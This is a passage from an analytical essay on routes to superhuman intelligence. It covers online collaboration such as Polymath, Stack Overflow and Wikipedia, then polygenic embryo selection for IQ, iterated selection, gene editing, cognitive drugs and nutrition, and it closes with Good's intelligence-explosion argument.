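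Mathematicians have a similar worry. Kalai (2026) was still hopeful in April 2026, when he announced plans in *Polymath News and AI* with Nissan Hajaj and Ido Kaminer to combine AI with Polymath projects. By September Tao was warning, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" it. Mathematicians may therefore stop sharing promising ideas. This would hurt Polymath more than ordinary research, because Polymath depended on people posting half-formed thoughts in public.

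Question sites have lost the most activity. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that posting on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. New questions on the site fell from around 200,000 a month at its peak in 2014 to fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. Part of that decline came before ChatGPT's release, and many users blamed strict moderators for it. Wikipedia has held up much better. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year, which it attributed partly to AI answers in search results. The danger for Wikipedia is more gradual, because people who never visit it are unlikely to become editors.

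In most of these cases, users have lost little capacity and often gained some. A programmer with a good AI model usually gets an answer sooner than they would have on Stack Overflow, and more old games now run on new machines. But people now play a smaller part in one another's work. This matters for Vinge's network route because a network in which AI does the thinking and people only ask the questions is much closer to his AI route.

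### The USENET group mind and Lanier's objection

Vinge was right that system administrators in 1993 relied on the USENET "group mind" to keep computers running. Someone with an obscure fault could post a description and hear from a stranger on another continent who had already fixed it. But this is search, the task that gains most from involving more people. Because the answer usually came from one person who knew it, the group did not have to understand anything beyond what its individual members understood.

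Later events also suggest that administrators needed the knowledge more than the live group. Web forums and Stack Overflow replaced USENET, and language models have now largely replaced them, yet computer systems have not collapsed. Vinge could fairly reply that much of the models' knowledge came from these discussions. The group was therefore an important source of the knowledge, but it no longer has to be present when someone uses it.

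Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the idea of a wise online collective in his 2006 essay "Digital Maoism". His complaint began with his own Wikipedia entry, which kept describing him as a film director even after he corrected it. He had made only one short experimental film. He thought people were starting to treat the collective as an authority in its own right, and in doing so were losing the individual voices and responsibility that make writing worth reading.

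Lanier argued that a collective does well when it does not set its own questions, when a simple result such as a single number can show how good an answer is, and when individuals control the quality of what goes in. The record since then supports him fairly well. Chess has fixed rules, Polymath's best-organised project had one number to lower, Foldit had a score, and the Equational Theories Project had Lean to check proofs. In each case, a few named people also chose the problem and organised the work.

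Wikipedia is an awkward case for Lanier, because no number measures the quality of an article and volunteers decide what to write about. The writer Clay Shirky replied to him that Wikipedia is a community of people who argue, keep records and enforce rules, not a hive mind. This is a good defence of Wikipedia, but it gives up the claim that Lanier was attacking, since Shirky credits the result to editors and their procedures rather than to a mind that emerges from the crowd.

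### Breadth, depth and speed

Crowds have succeeded in several fields, but no crowd has moved from one field to another by itself. Turning Foldit into a project on prime numbers would have required new software, a new measure of success and mostly new players. Online collaboration spans several fields because people can start separate projects on the Internet, and each project needed a founder who saw that a problem would suit a crowd.

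The evidence that online collaboration produces deep ideas is weaker. The virus enzyme was the only problem that experts had clearly tried and failed to solve first, and a handful of players solved it. In mathematics the decisive ideas often came from one person, who sometimes built on a crowd's earlier work. This fits the earlier finding that members of a group must be able to recognise and build on partial progress if the group is to do what they cannot do alone. A score or a proof checker makes this much easier, but it does not supply new ideas.

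Open collaboration has done best on speed. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof that P does not equal NP, which would have settled the most famous open question in computer science. An informal group on the Polymath wiki soon agreed that its errors were probably beyond repair, whereas ordinary refereeing can take months. Such rapid efforts depend on many experts dropping other work at once, and they rarely last. A chess team of thousands, by contrast, was slower than any of its members because it had to wait for a vote.

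All these projects relied mainly on volunteers with a few spare hours, so they test only the most loosely organised version of the network route. Companies and laboratories can pay people to stay, assign the dull tasks and keep working on a problem after the excitement has passed. If the Internet and its users do reach superhuman ability, they will more likely do so through such organisations than through projects open to everyone.

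## Selecting embryos for intelligence

Vinge's 1993 list also included biology, which would raise the intelligence of individual people instead of connecting them. The most direct method now on sale is embryo selection, the use of predicted traits to choose which embryo from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to implant. Doctors first judged embryos by how healthy they looked, and later tested them for severe genetic disorders. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* dates the next step to 2021, when the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen with scores that combine many genes. Those scores were for diseases, but since 2025 American companies have also openly sold rankings by predicted IQ.

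### Heritability

Selection can only work on differences that embryos inherit. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that goes with genetic differences:

*h*² = genetic variance / total variance

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 15², or 225. If heritability is 0.5, the genetic variance is 112.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10.6 points.

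Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If upbringing makes both kinds of twins equally alike, doubling the difference between their correlations gives the heritability. For example, if identical twins' IQs correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins' at 0.5, heritability is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. Twin studies of adults mostly give figures between 0.5 and 0.8.

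Heritability describes a population in a particular environment, not the share of one person's intelligence that comes from genes. High heritability does not rule out improvement by other means. Height is about 80 per cent heritable, yet average height in many countries rose by about ten centimetres over the twentieth century because people ate better and had fewer childhood infections.

### From DNA to a score

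Twin studies show that genes matter but not which ones. To find out, researchers run a genome-wide association study, in which they collect DNA and test results from a very large number of people and look at millions of places where the genetic code commonly differs by one letter. At each place a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given variant, and the researchers estimate how much the average test result changes with each copy. With so many comparisons, some variants will look important by luck, so researchers usually accept a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests.

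Each genetic variant has a tiny effect on intelligence, so researchers need enormous samples to detect it. The largest analyses of cognitive ability have grown from about 270,000 people to more than 430,000, which raised the number of common variants linked to it from 385 to 608.

A polygenic score adds these small effects up:

*S* = Σ*ⱼ* *βⱼ* · *xⱼ*

where *xⱼ* is the number of copies of variant *j* and *βⱼ* is its estimated effect. Suppose three variants add 0.10, 0.06 and −0.04 IQ points per copy. An embryo with 2, 1 and 0 copies scores 0.26, and one with 0, 1 and 2 copies scores −0.02. Real scores use anything from thousands of variants to millions. Companies advertise them as AI, but in The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* the geneticist Sasha Gusev points out that the result is still a weighted sum or very close to one.

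The usual measure of a score's accuracy is *R*², the share of the variance in the trait that the score explains. An *R*² of 10 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.32 between the score and the trait. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen, puts the highest *R*² attainable from common variants at about 33 per cent for existing intelligence tests. That is well below heritability estimates from twin studies. Rare variants probably explain part of the gap, and twin studies may also overstate heritability.

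### The gain from the best of several embryos

Embryos from the same parents differ because each parent passes on one of their two copies of every gene at random. If a variant has frequency *p*, a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of parents have exactly one copy. Each of these parents passes it on with probability ½, which adds a variance of ¼ to the number of copies an embryo inherits. Two parents therefore contribute a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) on average, while the variance across the population is 2*p*(1 − *p*). So siblings show half of the population's genetic variance, as long as people do not choose partners who resemble them in the trait.

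A score that explains a share *R*² of the variance in IQ then produces predictions that vary among siblings with a standard deviation of

*σ* = 15 · √(*R*² / 2)

Choosing the highest of *n* embryos gains *σ* times the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, that maximum is 1.54.

| Embryos | Expected maximum | *σ* = 7.5 (*R*² = 50%) | *σ* = 6.1 (*R*² = 33%) | *σ* = 3.4 (*R*² = 10%) |
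|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 3.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 7.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 9.4 points | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 15.3 points | 8.4 points |

The 7.5-point spread comes from a 2014 paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This is a high-end figure, since a score would have to capture about half of all variation in IQ to produce it. Even with such a score, ten times as many embryos would raise the gain by less than two thirds. Better scores also have diminishing returns, because doubling the gain requires quadrupling *R*².

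### Prediction within families

Some of a polygenic score's predictive power can come from upbringing. Educated parents tend to pass on variants associated with education and to give their children books, money and good schools. An association study of unrelated people therefore attributes some of the effect of upbringing to the variants. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home, so that part of the score does not help in choosing between them. *What do polygenic scores really predict*, from King's College London, defends using the combined effect of genes and upbringing for most purposes but names embryo selection as the exception.

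The best check is to compare adult siblings. Scores for educational attainment predict much less well between siblings than between unrelated people. Emily Merchant, a historian of science quoted by UC Davis, says the latest score explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues tested scores for intelligence and education and found that about half of their predictive power came from differences between families. Scores for height and body mass index lost less of their predictive power between siblings.

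Ehud Karavani and colleagues made the first thorough estimate of the gains from embryo selection in 2019. Using the polygenic scores available then, they expected the top-scoring of ten embryos to be about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height above the average. They also examined 28 large families whose children were already adults. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five.

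Gusev extended the calculation in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. A large sibling study had estimated that common variants explain 14 per cent of the variance in intelligence scores after controlling for family background. Gusev treats this as a ceiling for any score based on common variants, which limits the gain from ten embryos to about 6 points. The scores available when he wrote explained 4.9 per cent of the variance, which gives a gain of 3.6 points by the formula above. He adds that one person's results typically differ by 8 points between tests a month apart. This is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a real difference in ability remains after measurement errors average out over many tests.

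Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, reports better results. It tested its intelligence score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers. The score's correlation with a 13-question reasoning test was 0.41 across families and only about an eighth lower, 0.36, within them. A test this short measures ability imprecisely, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. After correcting for this and adding a smaller American sample, Herasight put the within-family correlation at 0.45. By the formula, the best of ten embryos would gain about 7 points.

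The correction accounts for much of the disagreement with Gusev. Before the correction, Herasight's score explains about 13 per cent of the variance within families, just under his ceiling. Correcting is reasonable in principle, since parents who select an embryo care about the child's ability, not luck on a particular test. But the size of the correction depends on an estimate of how noisy the test is. Herasight has also kept secret how it built the score, so outsiders can't reproduce it. One of the study's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the company disclosed the method.

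A gain of 5 to 7 points from ten embryos therefore looks plausible with the best current scores, but mainly for families of European descent, because most of the data come from people of that descent. Merchant says the education score explains almost none of the variance among people of colour. Scores also become less predictive over time. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, gives the extreme example of an education score derived from sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing today. An embryo chosen now will be an adult in the 2040s, when schools and jobs may reward somewhat different abilities.

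There are also signs that researchers do not fully understand what the scores measure. In UK Biobank, Alexander Young and colleagues found a correlation of −0.59 between variants' direct effects on a person's own cognitive ability and the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. If these estimates are right, variants that raise children's cognitive ability also tend to make parents provide a worse home for them. Gusev thinks unknown biases are distorting the estimates, because in a simulation the unrepresentativeness of the volunteers explained only part of the result.

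### The 14.3-point claim

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, launched its embryo service in June 2025 and presented new prediction models in September 2026. By November the company was attracting wide attention for a predicted difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. This is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The company estimates the gain over an average embryo at about 7.2 points.

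The formula confirms that reading. Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19 per cent of the variation within families, which gives a standard deviation of 4.6 points among siblings. The highest and lowest of ten draws are on average 3.08 standard deviations apart, or 14.2 points. For five embryos the same calculation gives 10.7 points, against the company's 10.8. The arithmetic is sound, but the headline figure is twice what parents could expect to gain. Without the test, their choice would be close to random with respect to IQ, so the right comparison is with the average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one.

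The 19 per cent may not be right. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, mentions an outside analysis that puts the advantage over an average embryo closer to 5 points. If that also refers to ten embryos, it implies that the score explains about half as much variance as Nucleus reports. Nucleus checked its predictions on about 40,000 adult siblings of European ancestry, but nobody has followed children whose parents selected them for intelligence.

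Even a true 7-point advantage would often fail to show in a particular family. Siblings' IQs correlate at roughly 0.5, and most of the difference between them comes from things the score doesn't capture. By Nucleus's own figures, the top-scoring embryo would grow up to be more intelligent than an average-scoring one about 70 per cent of the time. That is better than chance, but the score can't reliably identify which embryo would be the most intelligent.

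The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, reached a similar conclusion on 11 September 2026. It found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult, and recommended that the company change or drop several claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the company will appeal.

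### Losses in IVF and trade-offs between traits

Few couples have ten healthy embryos to choose from. Branwen puts the typical number at about five, and the best-scoring embryo may not survive freezing, may fail to implant or may be miscarried. If the best of five embryos always led to a birth, the expected gain would be 1.16 standard deviations, or 5.4 points with Nucleus's spread. If each transfer has only a 50 per cent chance of leading to a birth, and the couple works down from the highest score until a child is born, the expected gain falls to 0.66 standard deviations, or 3.1 points. Branwen modelled the whole process using data from two groups of IVF patients and the scores available in 2016. The gain was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other, compared with about 3 from the simple calculation for ten embryos.

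Couples who also select for other traits give up some of the gain in intelligence. If they give equal weight to IQ and to an unrelated trait, the expected gain in each is 1/√2, or 71 per cent, of what selecting for that trait alone would give. Nucleus's 7.2 points would fall to about 5.

Many traits are related, however, because one gene can influence several. Most of the known relationships favour selection for intelligence, since variants linked to higher test scores tend to be linked to better health. But the same variants are also linked to a slightly higher risk of autism, and Patrick Turley and colleagues warned in 2021 that selecting for educational attainment could raise the risk of bipolar disorder. Parents who use many genetic scores at once can check for such effects, but only for conditions that researchers have already studied.

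### Companies and professional bodies

Nucleus charges about $6,000, on top of the cost of IVF, to score up to 20 embryos. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus screens for some 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts height, body mass index, hair colour, eye colour and intelligence. Astral Codex Ten describes how Herasight entered the market with an IQ predictor supposedly worth 6 to 9 points and accused Nucleus of misleading and unreliable predictions. The Center for Genetics and Society (2025), an American campaign group, cites a *Guardian* report that British couples use an apparent legal loophole to buy such rankings, although British clinics are not allowed to select embryos this way themselves.

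Medical bodies almost uniformly oppose polygenic embryo testing in clinics. In AZoLifeSciences' *New ACMG Statement Urges Caution with Polygenic Risk Score Testing* (2024), the president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics says the testing is not recommended for clinical use. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine went further in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), an opinion it issued in December 2025. The society tells doctors not to offer the tests as a clinical service and places selection for traits such as intelligence outside reproductive medicine. It would allow testing only in research supervised by an ethics board. The European societies for human genetics and for human reproduction also consider clinical use premature.

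These bodies mostly judge selection against disease, where the companies have a better case. Herasight built scores for 17 diseases and tested them within families. Its *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* argues that the technology is ready and that buyers should demand within-family tests from every company. ASRM replies that large relative reductions in risk can be tiny in absolute terms. Selection might cut the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35 per cent, but only about 0.34 per cent of Americans have it, so the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points. The reduction can be much larger for families with a history of a disease. Intelligence has no such high-risk group. ASRM declines to discuss intelligence in its opinion, so the profession has rejected selection for IQ without giving a detailed argument against it.

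Geneticists are divided over embryo selection. Porneso writes that most academics dismissed it as close to science fiction until they learned that colleagues and friends were behind some of the companies.

### Ethical objections

The behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer calls these firms "new eugenics companies". In Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*, Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, answers that the "best" baby means one with less risk of disease, and that interested parents can also get a prediction of something like height. This doesn't defend ranking embryos by IQ. A better reply is that twentieth-century eugenics was wrong above all because states sterilised people against their will, whereas here parents choose for themselves. The Center for Genetics and Society still sees a continuity, because companies present selection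 as a good investment for families and the nation, much as early eugenicists presented better babies as a civic duty.

Parents may also feel less free than the companies suppose. Fechtel (2026) objects in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that screening pressures parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. This objection is strongest when intelligence helps people compete for something scarce, such as a university place, since everyone could pay for selection and end up ranked as before. It is weaker when one person's ability benefits others, as in medical research.

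In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) raises the issue of inequality, since some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. At 3 to 7 points, this advantage is probably smaller than the one rich parents already buy through housing and schools. Public funding could make screening available to more families, but funding alone would not help those whose ancestry makes the scores unreliable. Merchant worries less about a genetic divide than about how screening will affect social institutions. If schools or employers treated a score as a measure of potential, it could do harm even if it predicted poorly.

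ASRM similarly fears that parents might encourage or restrict a child's opportunities according to a score. A common reply to objections made on the child's behalf is that the child would not exist if the parents had chosen another embryo. That may answer objections to the choice itself, but it does not excuse how the parents treat the child afterwards. The philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued since 2001 that parents have a moral reason to choose the child likely to have the best life, and that this includes selecting for intelligence. His argument depends on intelligence making lives better, and the evidence for that is much stronger for income and health than for happiness.

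### Why the result is not superhuman

A 7-point gain would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. If every child gained 7 points, about one in 180 people would have an IQ above 145, compared with one in 740 now. But IVF accounts for only about 2 per cent of American births. If IVF children would otherwise have average scores and all gained 7 points, the number of people above 145 would rise by only 6 or 7 per cent, and the additional people would not be old enough to do research for two decades.

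Selecting from more embryos would not produce superhuman intelligence either. The best of a million embryos would on average be 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, or about 36 IQ points even with the generous spread that Shulman and Bostrom assume. A couple whose children would average 130 could then expect a child with an IQ of about 166. That is exceptional but well within the range of people already alive, and superhuman intelligence means going far beyond the most capable of them. Branwen expects that ordinary embryo selection, with the few embryos that IVF yields, will never raise a trait by more than about half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points.

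Shulman and Bostrom reached a similar view in their abstract, which MIRI's *New Paper* reprints. They thought selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years, with larger effects building up over several generations. They expected very large changes only if scientists could also make eggs and sperm from stem cells, because they could then repeat selection in the laboratory without waiting for each generation to grow up.

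## Repeated selection, gene editing and drugs

Selecting embryos over several rounds could raise intelligence more than a single round if the gains added up, and so could editing many genetic variants at once. Scientists have worked out both methods in theory, but nobody can yet use either in humans. Drugs and better nutrition are available now, but their effects are much smaller.

### Iterated embryo selection

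Iterated embryo selection repeats the selection over several generations of cells in the laboratory before any child is born. Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 paper, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes, gives four steps:

1. Test the DNA of a number of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, in six months or less.
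3. Combine these eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

Only an embryo from the last round goes into a womb. MIRI says it first described the technology in 2009, but Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* traces the idea to a 1998 paper by the geneticists Chris Haley and Peter Visscher.

The method is powerful because each round starts from the best embryos of the previous round. Suppose 1,024 unrelated donors form 512 couples and each couple produces ten embryos. The best embryo from each couple supplies the eggs or sperm for the next round, which has 256 couples, and so on until one couple is left in the tenth round. This uses 10,230 embryos in total. With the generous spread of 7.5 IQ points among siblings that Shulman and Bostrom assumed, each round gains 11.5 points, so ten rounds gain up to 115. If a single couple could produce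 all 10,230 embryos, the best would be only about 29 points above their average.

Shulman and Bostrom give upper limits of 65 IQ points for five such rounds and 130 for ten, and warn that returns diminish. These figures depend heavily on the genetic score used for selection. If the score explains 10 per cent of the variance in IQ, ten rounds would gain at most 52 points, giving a child of average donors an IQ of about 152. Many living people have IQs that high. To exceed the human range, breeders would need a much better score, more rounds or exceptional donors.

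The child in this example would hardly be related to anyone, because each of the 1,024 donors contributes only about a thousandth of the final embryo's DNA. With fewer donors, relatives would soon be mating with relatives, and the embryos would more often inherit two copies of a harmful variant. Shulman and Bostrom thought the weaker family tie could put parents off. Branwen therefore expects the method to compete with egg and sperm donation. A $100 million programme that supplied 52,000 births would cost about $2,000 per child. A couple who replaced only the egg or only the sperm would get half the gain.

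### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Repeated selection depends on turning stem cells into eggs and sperm. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy, fertile pups. This has been much harder with human cells. Since 2015 scientists have had reliable ways to make the earliest precursors of human eggs and sperm, but the share of cells that convert ranges from 1 to 40 per cent, depending on the batch, according to Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries*.

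Two groups got further in 2026:

- In June the company Conception announced early human egg cells, which it had made from blood cells by way of stem cells and miniature ovaries. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) says that it still has to grow them to maturity.
- In July Kotaro Sasaki and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania reported early human sperm cells. They mixed precursors made from stem cells with supporting cells from mouse testes and grew the mixture in the kidneys of live mice. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* adds that some cells began the division that eventually produces sperm. After six months most had stopped at an immature stage and none had become sperm, as Wen (2026), in *实验室培养精子*, reports.

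Six months for half the process suggests that a full round of selection could take longer than Shulman and Bostrom hoped. Some companies are nonetheless already trying to sell the result. In *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, Delange (2026) considers this too early.

Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon took another approach in 2025, which Michigan Public's *Scientists create human eggs in the lab, using skin cells* (2025) contrasts with the more common stem-cell method. The team replaced the nucleus of a donated egg with that of a skin cell, then made the egg discard half of its chromosomes. EMJ's *Human Skin Cells Become Eggs in Lab* reports that they made and fertilised 82 eggs, and that just under 9 per cent of the embryos developed far enough for a clinic to transfer them. Many embryos were abnormal. The researchers expect to need at least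 another decade, according to Discover Magazine's *Turning Skin Cells Into Viable Human Eggs Could be a Milestone*. The technique might help an infertile woman, but it uses one donated egg for every egg it makes, so it is poorly suited to producing thousands of embryos.

*Superbabies putting the pieces together* describes a proposal for a possible shortcut that would not use embryos. Scientists would make cells in a dish go through meiosis, test the results, fuse the two best and start again. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and leaves each new cell with one set. *George Church's lab gets closer to creating human eggs in a dish*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that Church's Harvard laboratory has taken stem cells about two thirds of the way through meiosis.

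Even a cell with ideal DNA may not grow into a healthy baby. Cells carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and some of these marks depend on whether a gene came from the mother or the father. Mistakes in them can cause serious conditions such as Angelman syndrome. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, considers getting these marks right the main bottleneck, more so than improving the scores or assembling the desired DNA. Cells also pick up mutations while they grow in the laboratory, so every additional round adds some that must be found and removed.

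### How much room is there above the human range?

The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that human genes leave enormous room for higher intelligence. Suppose 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence equally, and each person has two independent 50% chances to inherit the better version of each. The average person would have 10,000 of the 20,000 possible better copies, with a standard deviation of only about 71 because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The luckiest of eight billion people would have around 10,450, while someone with all 20,000 would be 141 standard deviations above average. In general, with *N* such variants the maximum is √(2*N*) standard deviations above average, so a trait affected by more variants has more room to increase.

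Hsu's rough estimate was 100 standard deviations, or more than 1,000 IQ points, though he doubted that IQ scores mean anything at that level. The argument needs only a small part of that range, and farm animals and crops show that large gains are possible. Branwen points to dairy cows, whose yearly milk output breeders raised from hundreds of litres to more than 10,000.

The weak point is the assumption that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up. They add up fairly well among people alive today, but we would expect that even if they stopped adding up far beyond the current human range. A pinch of salt improves a slightly undersalted soup, but a thousand pinches would ruin it. Many variants may likewise each help a little by pushing the same few properties of the brain in one direction, but together push them too far. *Superbabies putting the pieces together* makes a similar point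 about height, since a healthy ten-foot human is probably impossible however high the genetic score.

Cow breeding is also weaker evidence than it looks, because breeders could measure milk yield in every generation and drop the lines that fell ill. Iterated selection would run for ten generations without anyone seeing an adult. Branwen calls anything past about five standard deviations, or 75 IQ points, unknown territory, and suggests moving only a few standard deviations at a time and observing the resulting people. That is sensible, but waiting for them to grow up would give up most of the method's speed.

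### Editing many variants at once

Gene editing changes the DNA itself, so it doesn't depend on which variants the parents have. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV, and he went to prison for it. His experiment targeted a single gene. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) modelled what would happen if doctors could edit many genes.

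For a measurable trait such as blood pressure, the model is simple. If the undesirable version of variant *j* has frequency *qⱼ* and each copy shifts the trait by *aⱼ*, an average embryo has 2*qⱼ* copies, and replacing them all changes the trait by

Σ*ⱼ* 2 · *qⱼ* · *aⱼ*

For diseases, the calculation must also convert a person's underlying risk into a chance of falling ill. Visscher and colleagues assumed that known variants cause the diseases, and modelled editing the ten most useful variants for each disease.

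| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | After ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

They did not model intelligence, though they thought editing could conceivably change it on a large scale one day. Raising intelligence would be harder than reducing the risk of the diseases they modelled. The modelled risk of diabetes and heart disease falls so steeply because a few rare variants give strong protection and almost nobody has them. No one has found such variants for intelligence. Branwen estimates that a typical edit would add about 0.2 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would take at least 500 successful edits.

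It would probably take many more edits, because researchers mostly don't know which variants to change. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a variant that predicts intelligence is often just inherited along with the one that causes the difference. Such a variant is still useful for choosing between embryos, but editing it does nothing. Branwen thinks as few as one in ten of the known variants may be causal, which would raise the number of edits from 500 to 5,000. In Visscher and colleagues' model, being wrong about the two most important variants for heart disease shrank the reduction in risk from 32-fold to 9.5-fold.

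One variant also tends to affect several traits, so an edit that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another, and a large enough change might leave an embryo unable to develop. Editing tools also sometimes change the wrong place in the genome. Visscher and colleagues found that these stray edits would substantially reduce health or fertility if they occurred at a rate of 20 per cent or more and each did more than slight harm. They still expect that editing tens or hundreds of causal variants could become possible within about 30 years. *Nature* published a reply in the same issue, titled *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025). The case for editing to raise intelligence is weaker still, since a large gain would take on the order of hundreds of edits or more.

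### Companies and laws

Small, accurate edits to embryos are becoming more feasible. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported that they had edited early human embryos with far less damage to the chromosomes than in earlier experiments. They used base editing, which chemically changes one DNA letter instead of cutting through both strands. Egli says the technique is not ready for use in reproduction. D'Agostino reports that one co-author was the chief clinical officer of the embryo-screening company Nucleus, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed Preventive, a start-up that studies embryo editing. *How to Make Superbabies* advocates editing the genome on a larger scale and offers a technical roadmap for doing so, with intelligence among its targets.

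Scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit making children from edited embryos, as Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* points out. Britain and the United States have not joined the treaty, the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, but Britain bans the practice by statute. The United States has no outright ban, but since 2015 Congress has used the annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. A company could still look for a country with looser rules.

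### Editing adult brains

Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and adults can consent. In December 2023, two writers on the forum LessWrong, under the names GeneSmith and kman, proposed sending editing molecules into an adult's brain to change hundreds of genetic variants in the neurons.

The obvious obstacle to editing genes in the adult brain is delivery. The blood-brain barrier keeps out most large molecules, and the treatment would have to reach a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. *Superbabies putting the pieces together* notes that the gene therapies approved when it appeared mostly worked on blood cells or easily reached places such as the retina, and that none targeted more than one gene. Even perfect delivery might achieve little, since many of the relevant variants probably act while the brain is forming. Editing an adult's genes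 cannot rebuild a brain that has already grown, so the gain would almost certainly be smaller than from the same edits in an embryo.

### Drugs and nutrition

In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled the trials in healthy adults of three drugs reputed to make people cleverer. They found an average benefit of 0.12 standard deviations for modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, and 0.21 for the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin), but no reliable benefit from amphetamine, another stimulant. On an IQ scale the two benefits would be about 2 and 3 points, though the trials mostly measured abilities such as memory and attention, and only while the drug was active. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people each of the three drugs on separate occasions and asked them to choose which items to pack into a limited space for the highest total value. People on the drugs tried harder, but the quality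 of their effort fell.

Nutrition has done far more, mainly by preventing harm. In pooled studies, children who grow up with a severe lack of iodine score about 12 points lower than others, and iodised salt costs a few cents per person a year. The average gain from iodine programmes is smaller because most recipients are not severely deficient. A commenter on *SRG 4* puts it at perhaps 3 or 4 points. Another commenter estimates that removing lead from the environment raised American teenagers' scores by perhaps 5 points between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, and by little after that because little lead was left.

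Such changes may explain part of the Flynn effect, the rise in average test scores of about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Smaller families and more schooling may also have contributed. A century at that rate would add 30 points, more than any embryo test now on sale could. But the rise has stalled or reversed in several rich countries, and once a deficiency is corrected, there is nothing more to gain from correcting it. Better nutrition helps more people reach their existing potential, but it gives no reason to expect anyone to exceed the present human range.

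### The "ultraintelligent person"

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". A commenter on *SRG 4* tested the argument by replacing the machine with a person. An ultraintelligent person, who far surpasses everyone else at all intellectual activities, would also surpass them at improving people. This person could produce even better people, who could do the same, and ordinary people would be left far behind.

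The replies found gaps that also affect Good's version. Nobody has said how far "far surpass" is, and even a genius among wasps could not build a computer. One lifetime is also too short for a human genius to master every field, so "all intellectual activities" is a very demanding standard for a person.

Time is a bigger problem for the human version. Suppose each round of improvement needs some research, which takes *R* years at first and gets faster by a factor of *k* every round, followed by *G* years for the improved people to grow up and learn the field. Then *n* rounds take

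*n* · *G* + *R* · (1 + 1/*k* + 1/*k*² + … + 1/*k*ⁿ⁻¹) years

If *R* is 20 and *k* is 2, the research adds up to no more than 40 years however many rounds there are. But if *G* is 25, ten rounds take about 290 years, 250 of them spent waiting for each generation to grow up. If *G* were six months, as it might be for training a new AI model, ten rounds would take 45 years. Greater intelligence shortens the research but barely shortens childhood. The example also generously assumes that the research keeps getting faster, though each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

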